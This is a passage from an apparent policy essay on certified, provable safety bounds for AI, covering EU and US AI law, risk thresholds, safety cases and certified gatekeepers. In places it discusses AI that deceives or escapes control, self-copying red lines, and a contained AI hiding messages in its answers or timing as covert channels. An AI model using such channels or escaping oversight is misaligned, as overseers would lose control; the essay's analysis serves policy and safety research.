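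The comments on *Provably Safe AI* record the terms of the bet. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a verified lock design and at least three working copies. The lock must allow at least a thousand secure keys, and lockpickers must be able to study the design in advance. If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. He wins if one succeeds, and his opponent wins if they make credible attempts and fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity. The arbiter is a member of the team that runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared.

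The lock is a good test of the guaranteed-safe approach because it is small but still requires every part of the approach. The specification has to define picking, and one commenter asked whether the definition would cover an electronic key that adjusts its own shape using pressure sensors. The world model has to describe how metal behaves under forces that an opponent chooses. Omohundro suggested separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a lockpicker could learn nothing about the correct key from the part they can reach.

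The bet is still open, but Hatfield-Dodds will probably win. His opponent later wrote that the chance of beating him had fallen below 10 percent, because no relevant project combining physical and digital security had started in the previous six months. At the bet's odds, the opponent needs a chance of about 9 percent to break even. No lock that meets the terms appears to exist, and fewer than three months remain.

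If the year ends that way, the result will be weak evidence that a provably unpickable lock is impossible, since nobody seems to have made a serious attempt at one. Hatfield-Dodds had listed the lack of a serious attempt as one of the ways he might win. The result will be better evidence that, more than two years after the proposal, nobody wanted such a lock enough to pay for it.

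## Evidence from current AI law: what is required and what can be checked

Most of the many numbers in AI laws determine which models and developers the rules apply to. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's main law on advanced AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. None of these figures limits the probability of harm. Levy and Perl find that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

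Legislators have a practical reason to use computing thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that thresholds tend to be based on what people can measure, even where they can't fully measure the underlying risk. An official can check a developer's computing bill, but a large model that took a lot of computing to train isn't necessarily dangerous.

### The European duty to reach an acceptable risk

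The EU's AI Act places its most detailed safety duties on providers of *high-risk* systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity, so the grid controller in the earlier example would probably be covered.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to identify the risks of normal use and foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this, but in practice it is usually the provider, because most stand-alone high-risk systems need no outside certification before they go on sale. Authorities can examine the provider's reasoning later, but the Act sets no figure for acceptable risk that they could check it against.

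*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading "acceptable" using the older principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". British safety law applies this principle by requiring a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This test would help a court decide whether a grid company should have bought a second sensor, but the company still would not know in advance what yearly probability of a blackout is low enough, much the same difficulty that Montana's drivers had.

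Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the provider chooses the figure. If a provider declares that its fault detector misses at most 2 percent of faults and an inspector finds that it misses 6 percent, the provider has clearly broken the rule. If the provider had declared 6 percent, the inspector would have to argue that this level of accuracy is not "appropriate".

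Article 9(8) is the closest the Act comes to a certified bound. It requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. Because the thresholds must be set before testing, a provider can't choose one to fit the results, but it can still choose a lax one.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into products such as machinery, which already have their own safety laws, start on 2 August 2028.

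### Standards that could supply the numbers

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the recitals of the Omnibus. The Act relies on *harmonised standards*, which private European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow them, but under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system which conforms to a published harmonised standard meets the legal duties the standard covers.

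The law could therefore keep the word "acceptable" while a harmonised standard sets a numerical limit, such as 1 in 10,000 per year for grid controllers. The FAA's guidance does roughly the same for aircraft.

Progress on the harmonised standards has been slow. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (updated October 2026). The first standard appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management, so a company that follows it is presumed to meet Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. An auditor can use it to check whether a company manages its work properly, but the standard doesn't set a failure rate for the product. The other standards are still in development.

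A technical committee may also lack the legitimacy to decide how many blackouts a country should tolerate. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the writing of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Supporters of premise 2, who want society to choose the number, should probably care more about how these standards are written than about the wording of Article 9.

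### Providers that set their own limits

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They can show that they do so by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, or by other means.

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has each provider write its own criteria for acceptable risk and then decide whether its model meets them. The steps are:

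1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. For each risk, define measurable tiers. The provider has to define these in terms of what the model can do, and may add estimates of the risk itself.
3. Justify why a model that stays within the chosen tier poses an acceptable risk.
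4. Test the model and compare the result with the tier, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for later improvements in the model.
5. Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable.

The provider must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate may be in words. A provider could comply by describing a risk as "low" if it gave good reasons.

The provider has to commit itself before the test and explain its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But two providers with equally dangerous models can reach opposite conclusions and both follow the Code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's criterion, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios. Under this criterion, a model that made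 an attack ten times easier might not be critical if a determined attacker could have carried it out without the model.

Another loophole is *marginal risk*, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. If the baseline is whatever competitors already sell, a dangerous model may add very little risk relative to it. The baseline can also rise over time. If each new model may be 10 percent riskier than the last, the tenth will be about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline, even though every model met the criterion. A fixed limit on total risk would not rise with each new model.

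The AI Office has started to narrow the loophole. In a report on a July 2026 meeting with companies that signed the Code, the Office said they may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

The Code also requires providers to assign responsibility for four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for this. An investigator can then find out who approved a release and whether that person had the necessary information.

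### What the Commission can inspect and fine

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). If documents aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and its access can extend to the source code. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

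The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, supplying misleading information or refusing access. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. These powers would make it hard for a company to hide from the regulator that a safety claim is false.

The Commission can't learn how much risk is too much just by having access to a model. Suppose its experts find that a model gives useful help with one in 50 requests about a dangerous virus. They can check whether this matches the provider's own test results and whether it exceeds the provider's risk tier. If it doesn't exceed the tier, the Commission has to argue that the tier was unreasonable. It might win, but it would have to make the argument again for each provider.

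Providers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to follow, and by October 2026 the European Commission hadn't requested one. Following the Code doesn't give a provider the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. The AI Office has meanwhile worked on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, the subject of the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

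### The American states and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law gives numbers for the severity of the harm but doesn't say how probable it must be. A certified bound would supply a number for the probability.

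California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess their models and reduce the risks. They must follow that framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for these companies, though a public finding that one of them lied about safety could cost it much more. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier draft would have required one from 2030, but the legislature removed that provision.

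New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set a true, though vague, limit on risk: it forbade developers to release a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced this limit with duties much like California's. New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident, has a new office to oversee developers, and can seek up to $3 million in penalties for repeat violations.

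California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified would have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage. Each body would have had its own plan for keeping risks acceptable, so it could have required a certified bound on risk. But developers could have chosen which body to pay, which would have given the bodies an incentive to make their tests easy.

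The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Unlike SB 53, it includes an outside auditor, but without a legal standard the auditor can only compare a company's conduct with its promises.

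| Law or agreement | Position in December 2026 | Who decides what risk is acceptable | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 | The provider, until a standard supplies a figure | Risk file, test results, declared accuracy |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can fine since August 2026 | The provider, subject to the Commission's review | Framework, reports, the model itself |
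| California SB 53 | In force | The developer | Published framework, incident reports, truth of statements |
| New York RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | The developer | Much the same as in California |
| California SB 813, as introduced | A proposal | A private certifying body | Whatever that body requires |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | No legal rule | What the company shows its auditor |

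### Proposals to add a number

Researchers have suggested ways to fill the gap. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A *capability threshold* is an ability that a model must not have without extra safeguards, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided. A *risk threshold* limits the harm that is acceptable. For example, it might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the probability of a billion-dollar cyberattack.

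Companies mostly use capability thresholds, worded in ways that are hard to compare. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises the phrase "meaningful uplift", which companies use for help with biological weapons, because it lacks the figures that consistent enforcement would need. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of three leading developers. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm expected, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

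One proposal is a common floor based on *expected harm*, the average harm per year. For each type of attack, this is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the probability of success and the damage per success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed and each success costs $500,000. The expected harm is $100 million. If a new model raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3 percent, expected harm rises by $80 million to $180 million. If selling the model only to vetted customers cuts the exposure to a quarter, the increase is $20 million.

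This method makes the assumptions visible, so an auditor can question each one, but the inputs are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a rule let a model add 0.1 percent to that total, the allowance would be $500 million, with a range from $100 million to $1 billion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, and a regulator who used that figure would set the allowance about 30 times lower than one based on the central estimate. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values for the model's effect as illustrative. For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support any figure.

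Expected harm also obscures what a guarantee is meant to control. An average of $20 million a year could mean a certain loss of $20 million every year or a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $20 billion disaster. Most people would want to regulate these differently, and the societal risk curves that Dalrymple and colleagues favour distinguish between the two.

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues would measure the rate of AI progress instead of harm. They would work out the normal trend and take action if a model broke it. The rate of progress is easier to audit than a probability of catastrophe, but a break in the trend shows only that the rate has changed, and a regulator would still have to decide how dangerous the change was.

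### Whether a number should decide

Koessler and her colleagues recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think that risk thresholds are better in principle, because people care about harm rather than test scores, but that nobody can yet estimate risk reliably enough. They also think regulators, not companies, should ultimately set the risk thresholds. Anterola and colleagues follow this advice and don't use their calculation to determine whether a company may release a model.

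There is a strong case for caution about letting a risk estimate alone decide whether a system passes. If the legal limit is 1 in 10,000 and estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a system with a true risk of 1 in 2,000 could be estimated at 1 in 20,000 and pass. A much safer system, with a true risk of 1 in 50,000, could be estimated at 1 in 5,000 and fail. The estimates from the seven teams that studied the ammonia plant differed by more than this. Relying on the estimate alone also gives companies a reason to lower the estimate instead of making the system safer.

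*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises regulators to leave an adequate safety margin for such errors. In this example, the regulator could require an estimate below 1 in 100,000. That would keep out every system above the true limit but also reject many that were safe enough.

However, a number that only informs a decision is hard to enforce, because the company can always say that it considered the figure and then weighed other things. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses a compromise. In its guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is normally intolerable for members of the public, and that a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the company has to show that further precautions would cost too much for what they achieve.

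A regulator could also require a company to show that its system's risk is below the limit, but still make it satisfy the other rules before granting permission. The FAA similarly rejects calculations that contradict experience and designs in which one failure causes a catastrophe. This seems the better way to use an uncertain bound for AI, because an error in the calculation couldn't by itself get a system approved.

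### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The author starts from a main claim, such as "this controller will not cause a blackout more than once in 10,000 years", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. A proof might support one claim, a test another and maintenance records a third.

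Under the Code of Practice, a provider must send the AI Office a report before releasing a model, explaining why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it left, and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

A probability for the top-level claim of a safety case has to account for the doubt about every claim that supports it. If a safety case depends on five claims and each has a 1 percent chance of being false, there may be a 5 percent chance that at least one is false, which is 500 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. A proof can remove almost all the doubt about one claim, but the doubt about the other four remains. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to quantify confidence in an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. The team found this difficult, although the attempt helped them improve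 the argument.

A regulator might therefore get more from a safety case by requiring a certified bound for particular claims than by requiring one overall figure.

### What an auditor can enforce now

An auditor applying these laws today can check whether a company has a framework, published it, ran the tests it promised and reported incidents on time. The auditor can also expose a lie by comparing the company's public statements with its internal records. If the company commits in its framework not to release a model above a certain score, the auditor can check the score.

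These checks are useful because a company that must write down its threshold in advance will find it harder to ignore a bad result, and because a false statement is much easier to prove than an unreasonable risk. But the checks resemble the inspection of a food company's hazard plan. A developer could pass them all with a dangerous model if it described the danger honestly and set its own limit high enough.

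Laws such as SB 53 also give developers a reason to be vague, because a promise of "robust safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise of a failure rate below 1 in a million.

### Where a certified bound could enter

Most of these laws could accommodate a certified bound without new legislation. In Europe, a provider of a grid controller could use one as its threshold under Article 9(8) and submit the proof certificate with its test results. The standards bodies could then write the bound into a harmonised standard. Other providers would have a reason to follow, because those who conformed to the standard would be presumed to comply with the law.

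Article 9 also requires providers to reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". This wording could give premise 4 some legal force. Once one company sold a grid controller with a certified bound, an authority could ask a competitor why its controller had none. The competitor might answer that its grid was different or that the proof covered only a simplified model.

Under a similar provision in the Code, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least "the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If certified bounds became the best available method for some component, such as a program that screens orders to a DNA synthesis machine, the AI Office could expect signatories to use them. But the Code covers models, not the systems that customers build with them, so it is poorly suited to bounds that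 depend on a customer's equipment.

In California and New York, a developer could put a certified bound in its published framework, which would turn a voluntary figure into an enforceable promise. For example, the framework might state that the developer's screening program lets through a listed sequence at most once in a million orders. The state could then run the proof checker and confirm that the certified program was the one in use. If the developer had replaced the program without disclosing the change, it would have violated its framework and probably made a false statement.

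Few developers would volunteer a certified bound while vaguer promises are safer for them. SB 53 offers one way around this because it requires large developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards. If a recognised standard included a certified bound, a developer that left it out would at least have to explain the omission publicly. A law like SB 813 could go further by protecting developers from lawsuits if they provide the bound, which might make them want to provide it.

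## The objection that no certifiable general-purpose system exists to mandate

The certified bounds that current law could accommodate are mostly for narrow products, such as a grid controller or a program that screens DNA orders. Many people worry more about general-purpose systems such as large language models, which accept almost any request. Critics say a regulator can't require a certified bound for these systems because no developer could supply one. Nobody knows how to specify harm for a system that answers any question, let alone limit the probability of that harm.

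Critics say that even if a developer built a safe chatbot, a regulator would have no way to certify that it was safe. Industries have met rules they once called impossible, as carmakers did with exhaust limits, but everyone in that dispute knew how to measure exhaust.

### Why nobody can certify a chatbot

A quantitative guarantee needs a safety specification, a world model and a verifier, and a general-purpose system makes all three hard to supply.

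The specification for a grid controller can define a blackout in one sentence, but no list of the harms a chatbot can cause would be complete. A chatbot can give the wrong dose of a medicine, write a convincing lie or explain how to break into a computer. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, acknowledged to journalists that general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to write down easily what "safe" means, as Gu reported in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (2025).

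To support a proof that a chatbot won't misinform anyone, the world model would have to include the people who read its answers. Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, does not expect "chatbots that come with proofs that they will never misinform". A developer can't know whose mind to model, because a user might post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

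Ammann also quotes the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, who wrote that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". An *open world* is one where things can happen that the modeller never thought of. A proof would have to allow for all of them, which Dietterich says would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance.

The verifier would have to reason about billions of numbers inside the model. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an October 2025 post by the writer of a newsletter on guaranteed-safe AI, calls applying formal methods to the trained network itself a "nonstarter". The post treats a 2024 study by Gross and others as the last real chance of success. They proved facts about tiny versions of the networks behind language models, but the computation required grew almost with the cube of the network's width. At that rate, verifying a network 500 times as wide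 would take up to 125 million times as much computation, even if its task stayed equally simple.

Dickson also argues from the lack of examples. A proof that a drone could never hurt anyone would be worth a lot of money even without advanced AI, so if such proofs were practical, somebody would probably have produced one. This argument was good in 2024 and has weakened only a little since. AI has made proofs easier to produce, but Dickson thinks the modelling is harder than the proof. He expects AI to solve it only when AI is already too powerful for the solution to help.

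Many supporters of the research concede that the objection holds today. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of AI researchers, expresses hope for risk bounds like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. But it concludes that, with current methods, "it is not possible to use these techniques to make strong assurance" about how the most advanced systems will behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) repeats the sentence almost word for word. Its steering committee includes Russell and Tegmark, who both want more work on provable safety.

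### What the supporters concede

Ammann writes that guaranteed-safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She thinks it suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids, supply chains and research processes. It can work for problems that involve large numbers of people, since the demand of a million homes is fairly predictable, but not for problems that depend on one person's decisions.

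Hatfield-Dodds found such concessions frustrating. In a comment on Ammann's post, he wrote that advocates describe the method as suited to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss its feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue for its importance. He admitted that different people often make the two claims.

Hatfield-Dodds also called the agenda "vaporware", meaning a product that people promote but never deliver. Another commenter thought this unfair, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was less than a year old and ARIA was funding projects that would test the agenda. ARIA has since turned its programme towards cybersecurity, so the first tests will mostly be on software.

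The complaint about feasibility and importance matters a great deal for regulation. If the reason for a mandate is that chatbots might help terrorists, a certified grid controller does not show that the mandate is feasible, because it does not show that chatbots can be certified.

Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to something fairly general, because developers could use the same process to build each one. The AI she has in mind would be capable enough to manipulate people or copy itself to other computers, so nobody should interact with it directly. It would work inside a secure container, and only verified results would come out.

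One commenter asked her to be more explicit. If the proposal means not building such systems for open-ended use, the commenter wanted advocates to admit it. If it means using them only for tasks with verifiable answers, they wanted to know what fraction of economically valuable work that would cover. Nobody in the discussion gave a figure. A regulator could make either option a rule, but the two rules would restrict very different things.

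### Forbidding general systems until one complies

Russell would put the burden on developers. The Verge Today reported that he told a press briefing on global limits for AI that companies "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) In written testimony to the US Senate, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he described his research problem as how people can forever keep power over entities that become more powerful than themselves. If that is the problem, it would be strange to let a developer proceed just because nobody had yet solved it.

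*Affirmative safety* notes that other high-risk industries already place the burden of proving safety on the developer. A drug company can't sell a new medicine by arguing that nobody knows how to test it.

This reply defeats the objection logically, because a regulator can impose a rule that nobody can meet. Such a rule would also be easy to enforce against a company that sells its system openly, since an inspector would only have to ask for the certificate. But the number in the rule would no longer matter, because a limit of 1 in 100 would exclude every large language model, as would a limit of 1 in a billion. The rule would ban these systems until one could be certified, and if the critics are right, that would never happen.

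Such a ban would have many opponents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and their co-authors cite an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI, which implies that about 1.5 billion do. Congress stopped regulators from requiring the ignition interlock because drivers disliked it, and a ban on chatbots would annoy far more people. Under that pressure, officials might accept weaker proof, such as lengthy written assurances. The requirement would then resemble a management-based rule, and large companies with compliance departments would find it easiest to satisfy.

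In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose a narrower ban, which would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*. These are AI systems that pursue goals through plans extending far into the future. Cohen and colleagues argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this. Their underlying concern, stated in the abstract, is that regulation has to prepare for AI systems that nobody can test safely.

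A legislature could pass this ban more easily, because a chatbot that answers one question at a time could remain legal. But the boundary would be hard to police. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds points out that a user can ask a tool for the best next action, send the answer to a robot and repeat. A few lines of code turn the permitted product into something much closer to the banned one. Cohen and colleagues would also require developers to report and would control the resources needed to build these agents. An inspector can count computer chips more easily than judge whether an agent plans too well.

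Russell has another way to narrow the rule, which is to list behaviours that a system must never show. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives three examples of these *red lines*: copying itself without permission, breaking into computer systems and enabling the development of weapons of mass destruction. It sees them as a possible foundation for provably safe systems. They differ a good deal in how easily anyone could specify them:

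- **Copying itself** is fairly easy to define for a system in a closed data centre, where network equipment can block and record every transfer large enough to contain the model.
- **Breaking into computers** depends on permission. The same commands are lawful if the computer's owner has hired someone to test its security, so the specification must cover who agreed to what.
- **Enabling weapons development** depends on what the reader already knows and does next, which brings back Dickson's problem.

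According to Fortune (2023), Russell suggested immediately removing any system that crosses a red line from the market and fining its developer 10 percent of annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion would pay €2 billion, compared with a maximum of €600 million under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Such a fine is a strong deterrent, but it applies only after a breach. Only the first red line seems close to something a developer could prove in advance.

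A ban on sales would also not cover systems that developers use internally but don't sell. Bengio, Kankanhalli and their co-authors report that developers first use their most capable models internally, without outside oversight. A ban on building such systems would cover internal use, but inspectors would have to find the development work before there was a product to examine.

### Setting the standard now for a later date

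A legislature could instead announce the bound now and require general-purpose systems to meet it in, say, 2032. The Clean Air Act set its limits before any car could meet them, and most new cars had converters within five years. Companies would have time to do the research and a reason to pay for it.

Whether companies would pay for the research depends on how likely it is to succeed and how likely the government is to keep to its deadline. Suppose exclusion from the market would cost a company £5 billion and the research would cost £1 billion. The research is worth funding if the two probabilities multiplied together exceed one in five. If the engineers are 90 percent confident of success, the company should fund it even if it thinks the deadline has only a 25 percent chance of holding. If they give the research a 10 percent chance, it isn't worth funding even if the deadline is certain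 to hold, and the company would do better to spend the money on lobbying.

The carmakers were much closer to the first case. Both they and the government could measure how far each test car was from the limit. Nobody can say how far a chatbot is from a certified bound on harm, so neither a company nor a regulator could tell in 2029 whether the work was on schedule. Until 2032 the regulator could enforce little beyond progress reports. After that it would have to ban the systems or postpone the rule, as the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems when the technical standards weren't ready.

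A deadline makes more sense for narrower requirements, where progress is visible. For example, a law could give makers of DNA synthesis machines three years to install a verified screening program. An inspector could check for the specification after one year and the proof after two.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest a less formal kind of preparation. They observe that societies tend to act only after a threat has caused harm, and then want protection quickly. If an AI-powered attack brought down a power grid, politicians would look for something they could require at once. Small demonstration networks, with verified hardware and software throughout, could show them that secure infrastructure was possible. Such networks are cheap, and they would be useful even if no general-purpose system ever qualified. But a hurried legislature might adopt a limit that nobody had debated.

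### Requiring bounds one domain at a time

The most direct way to apply Ammann's concession is to regulate only the domains where the method works. The energy regulator would require a certified bound for AI that controls a grid, and the transport regulator would require one for AI that controls trains. These agencies already know their industries and can refuse permission to operate. The lack of a certifiable chatbot would not matter, because no regulator would require one.

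A system built for a narrow domain can still have a complex controller. Omohundro has written that makers of self-driving cars will need to give the public machine-checkable certificates covering every level of the vehicle, from its chips to its AI. He considers existing techniques effective for software, operating systems and chips, but concedes that nobody yet understands in detail how controllers work when they are based on transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A carmaker that used such a controller would face much the same problem as a chatbot maker, unless a simpler system could always take over and bring the car to a safe stop.

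Many jobs also contain both kinds of task. A regulator might require a certified bound for the controller of a hospital infusion pump, because engineers can specify how much of a drug is too much. A nurse who uses the pump may also use a general assistant to summarise a patient's history. If the summary leaves out an allergy, the pump can stay within its certified bound and still deliver a drug that harms the patient.

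The regulator also has to decide when an AI system is controlling something. If a grid engineer asks a general assistant for the best settings and types them in by hand, the company can say that a person controls the grid. The regulator could close this gap by requiring every command to pass the same certified check, whoever or whatever suggested it. It would then be certifying part of the grid and would not need to certify the assistant.

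### Certifying the parts around the model

The fourth reply generalises that solution. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a guarantee can cover an AI system's output even if nobody can interpret the system. The uncertified model proposes an action with a proof that the action meets the specification. A small certified gatekeeper checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid. The October 2025 post recommends the same arrangement, although it rejects proofs about the model itself.

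Omohundro replied to Hatfield-Dodds's ridicule in a comment on Ammann's post, explaining how this would work for DNA. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the synthesis machine would refuse all others. He wrote that he and Tegmark had never intended a machine to judge which sequences are safe for humans. The proof would only have to show that nobody, including a hostile AI, could make the machine ignore the list.

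A list of permitted sequences is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it also stops dangerous sequences that nobody has thought of. But researchers often order DNA because nobody has made it before, so the board would have to approve each new sequence. Hatfield-Dodds raised this difficulty in 2024, when he challenged supporters to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocked unsafe outcomes without blocking valuable research on biosecurity.

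Software permissions are an easier case. Amazon's cloud business uses the proof language Lean to verify Cedar, a language for stating who may do what in a computer system, according to Stanford's *Asking the Right Question* (2026). Suppose a shop uses such rules to let an AI agent refund customers up to £50. A proof could show that the software never allows a larger refund. A fraudster could still trick the agent into issuing 2,000 refunds of £49, a loss of £98,000, unless the rules also limited the daily total. *Asking the Right Question* acknowledges that people still have to decide whether they are proving the right thing.

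Ammann proposes to address the subtler danger that a contained AI hides messages in its answers by requiring the system to prove that its answer is the only correct one. The system could then choose only between giving that answer and declining, which conveys at most one bit. This might work for a scheduling problem with a single best solution, but it can't work for a chatbot, because a question has many acceptable answers and a 500-word reply contains something like 2,500 bits. A commenter added that the system might send signals by varying how long it took to answer, much like the covert channels that troubled developers under the Orange Book.

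Of the four replies, this one gives an inspector the most to check: the component's certificate, whether the installed version matches it, and whether any command can bypass the component. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which ranks formal verification ninth in importance, argues that securing only the parts that people can define formally would still greatly reduce the ways an AI agent could exploit a system. This modest claim is probably true. The October 2025 post likewise describes formal verification as one slice of Swiss cheese, a layer of protection with holes that needs other layers behind it. Omohundro told the post's author that he would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world than fully accept that view.

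### Why narrow mandates need limits on general systems

Certified domains and certified components both leave uncertified general-purpose systems on the market, and users can turn to them for the same task. Suppose the law requires a bound for AI that helps design chemical processes. The certified product gives dangerous help at most once in a million requests, while an uncertified general assistant does so once in a thousand. The combined rate depends almost entirely on how many requests go to the uncertified system:

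| Share of requests sent to the uncertified system | Combined rate of dangerous help |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 percent | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 5 percent | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 20 percent | about 1 in 5,000 |

If a fifth of the requests go elsewhere, the combined rate is about 200 times the certified limit, even though every certified product complies. Users would have ordinary reasons to switch. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that conventional software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, and a certified product may also cost more or refuse more requests.

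The table understates the problem because it assumes that the people who switch are typical users. Someone who wants to make a poison has the strongest reason to leave a product that refuses to help. In the worst case, the certified product prevents accidents among honest users but has no effect on deliberate misuse.

Uncertified systems can also cause harm outside the certified domain, or undermine the assumptions inside it. The world model for a certified grid controller may assume that demand follows the weather and people's habits. If criminals use a general-purpose system to break into a million home thermostats and switch them all on at once, that assumption fails. The grid then loses power even though the certificate is still valid for the model. The company could widen the range of demand in its model, but its bound would then depend on a guess about what somebody else's unrestricted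 AI might do.

Gatekeepers are less vulnerable where every harmful plan requires the same kind of machine. A terrorist can ask any chatbot for a virus design but still needs somebody to make the DNA. If every synthesis machine had a certified gatekeeper, it would matter much less which model had produced the design. The law would need to cover every machine, including old ones and those in other countries. But a chatbot can persuade someone to do something terrible without its words passing through any such machine.

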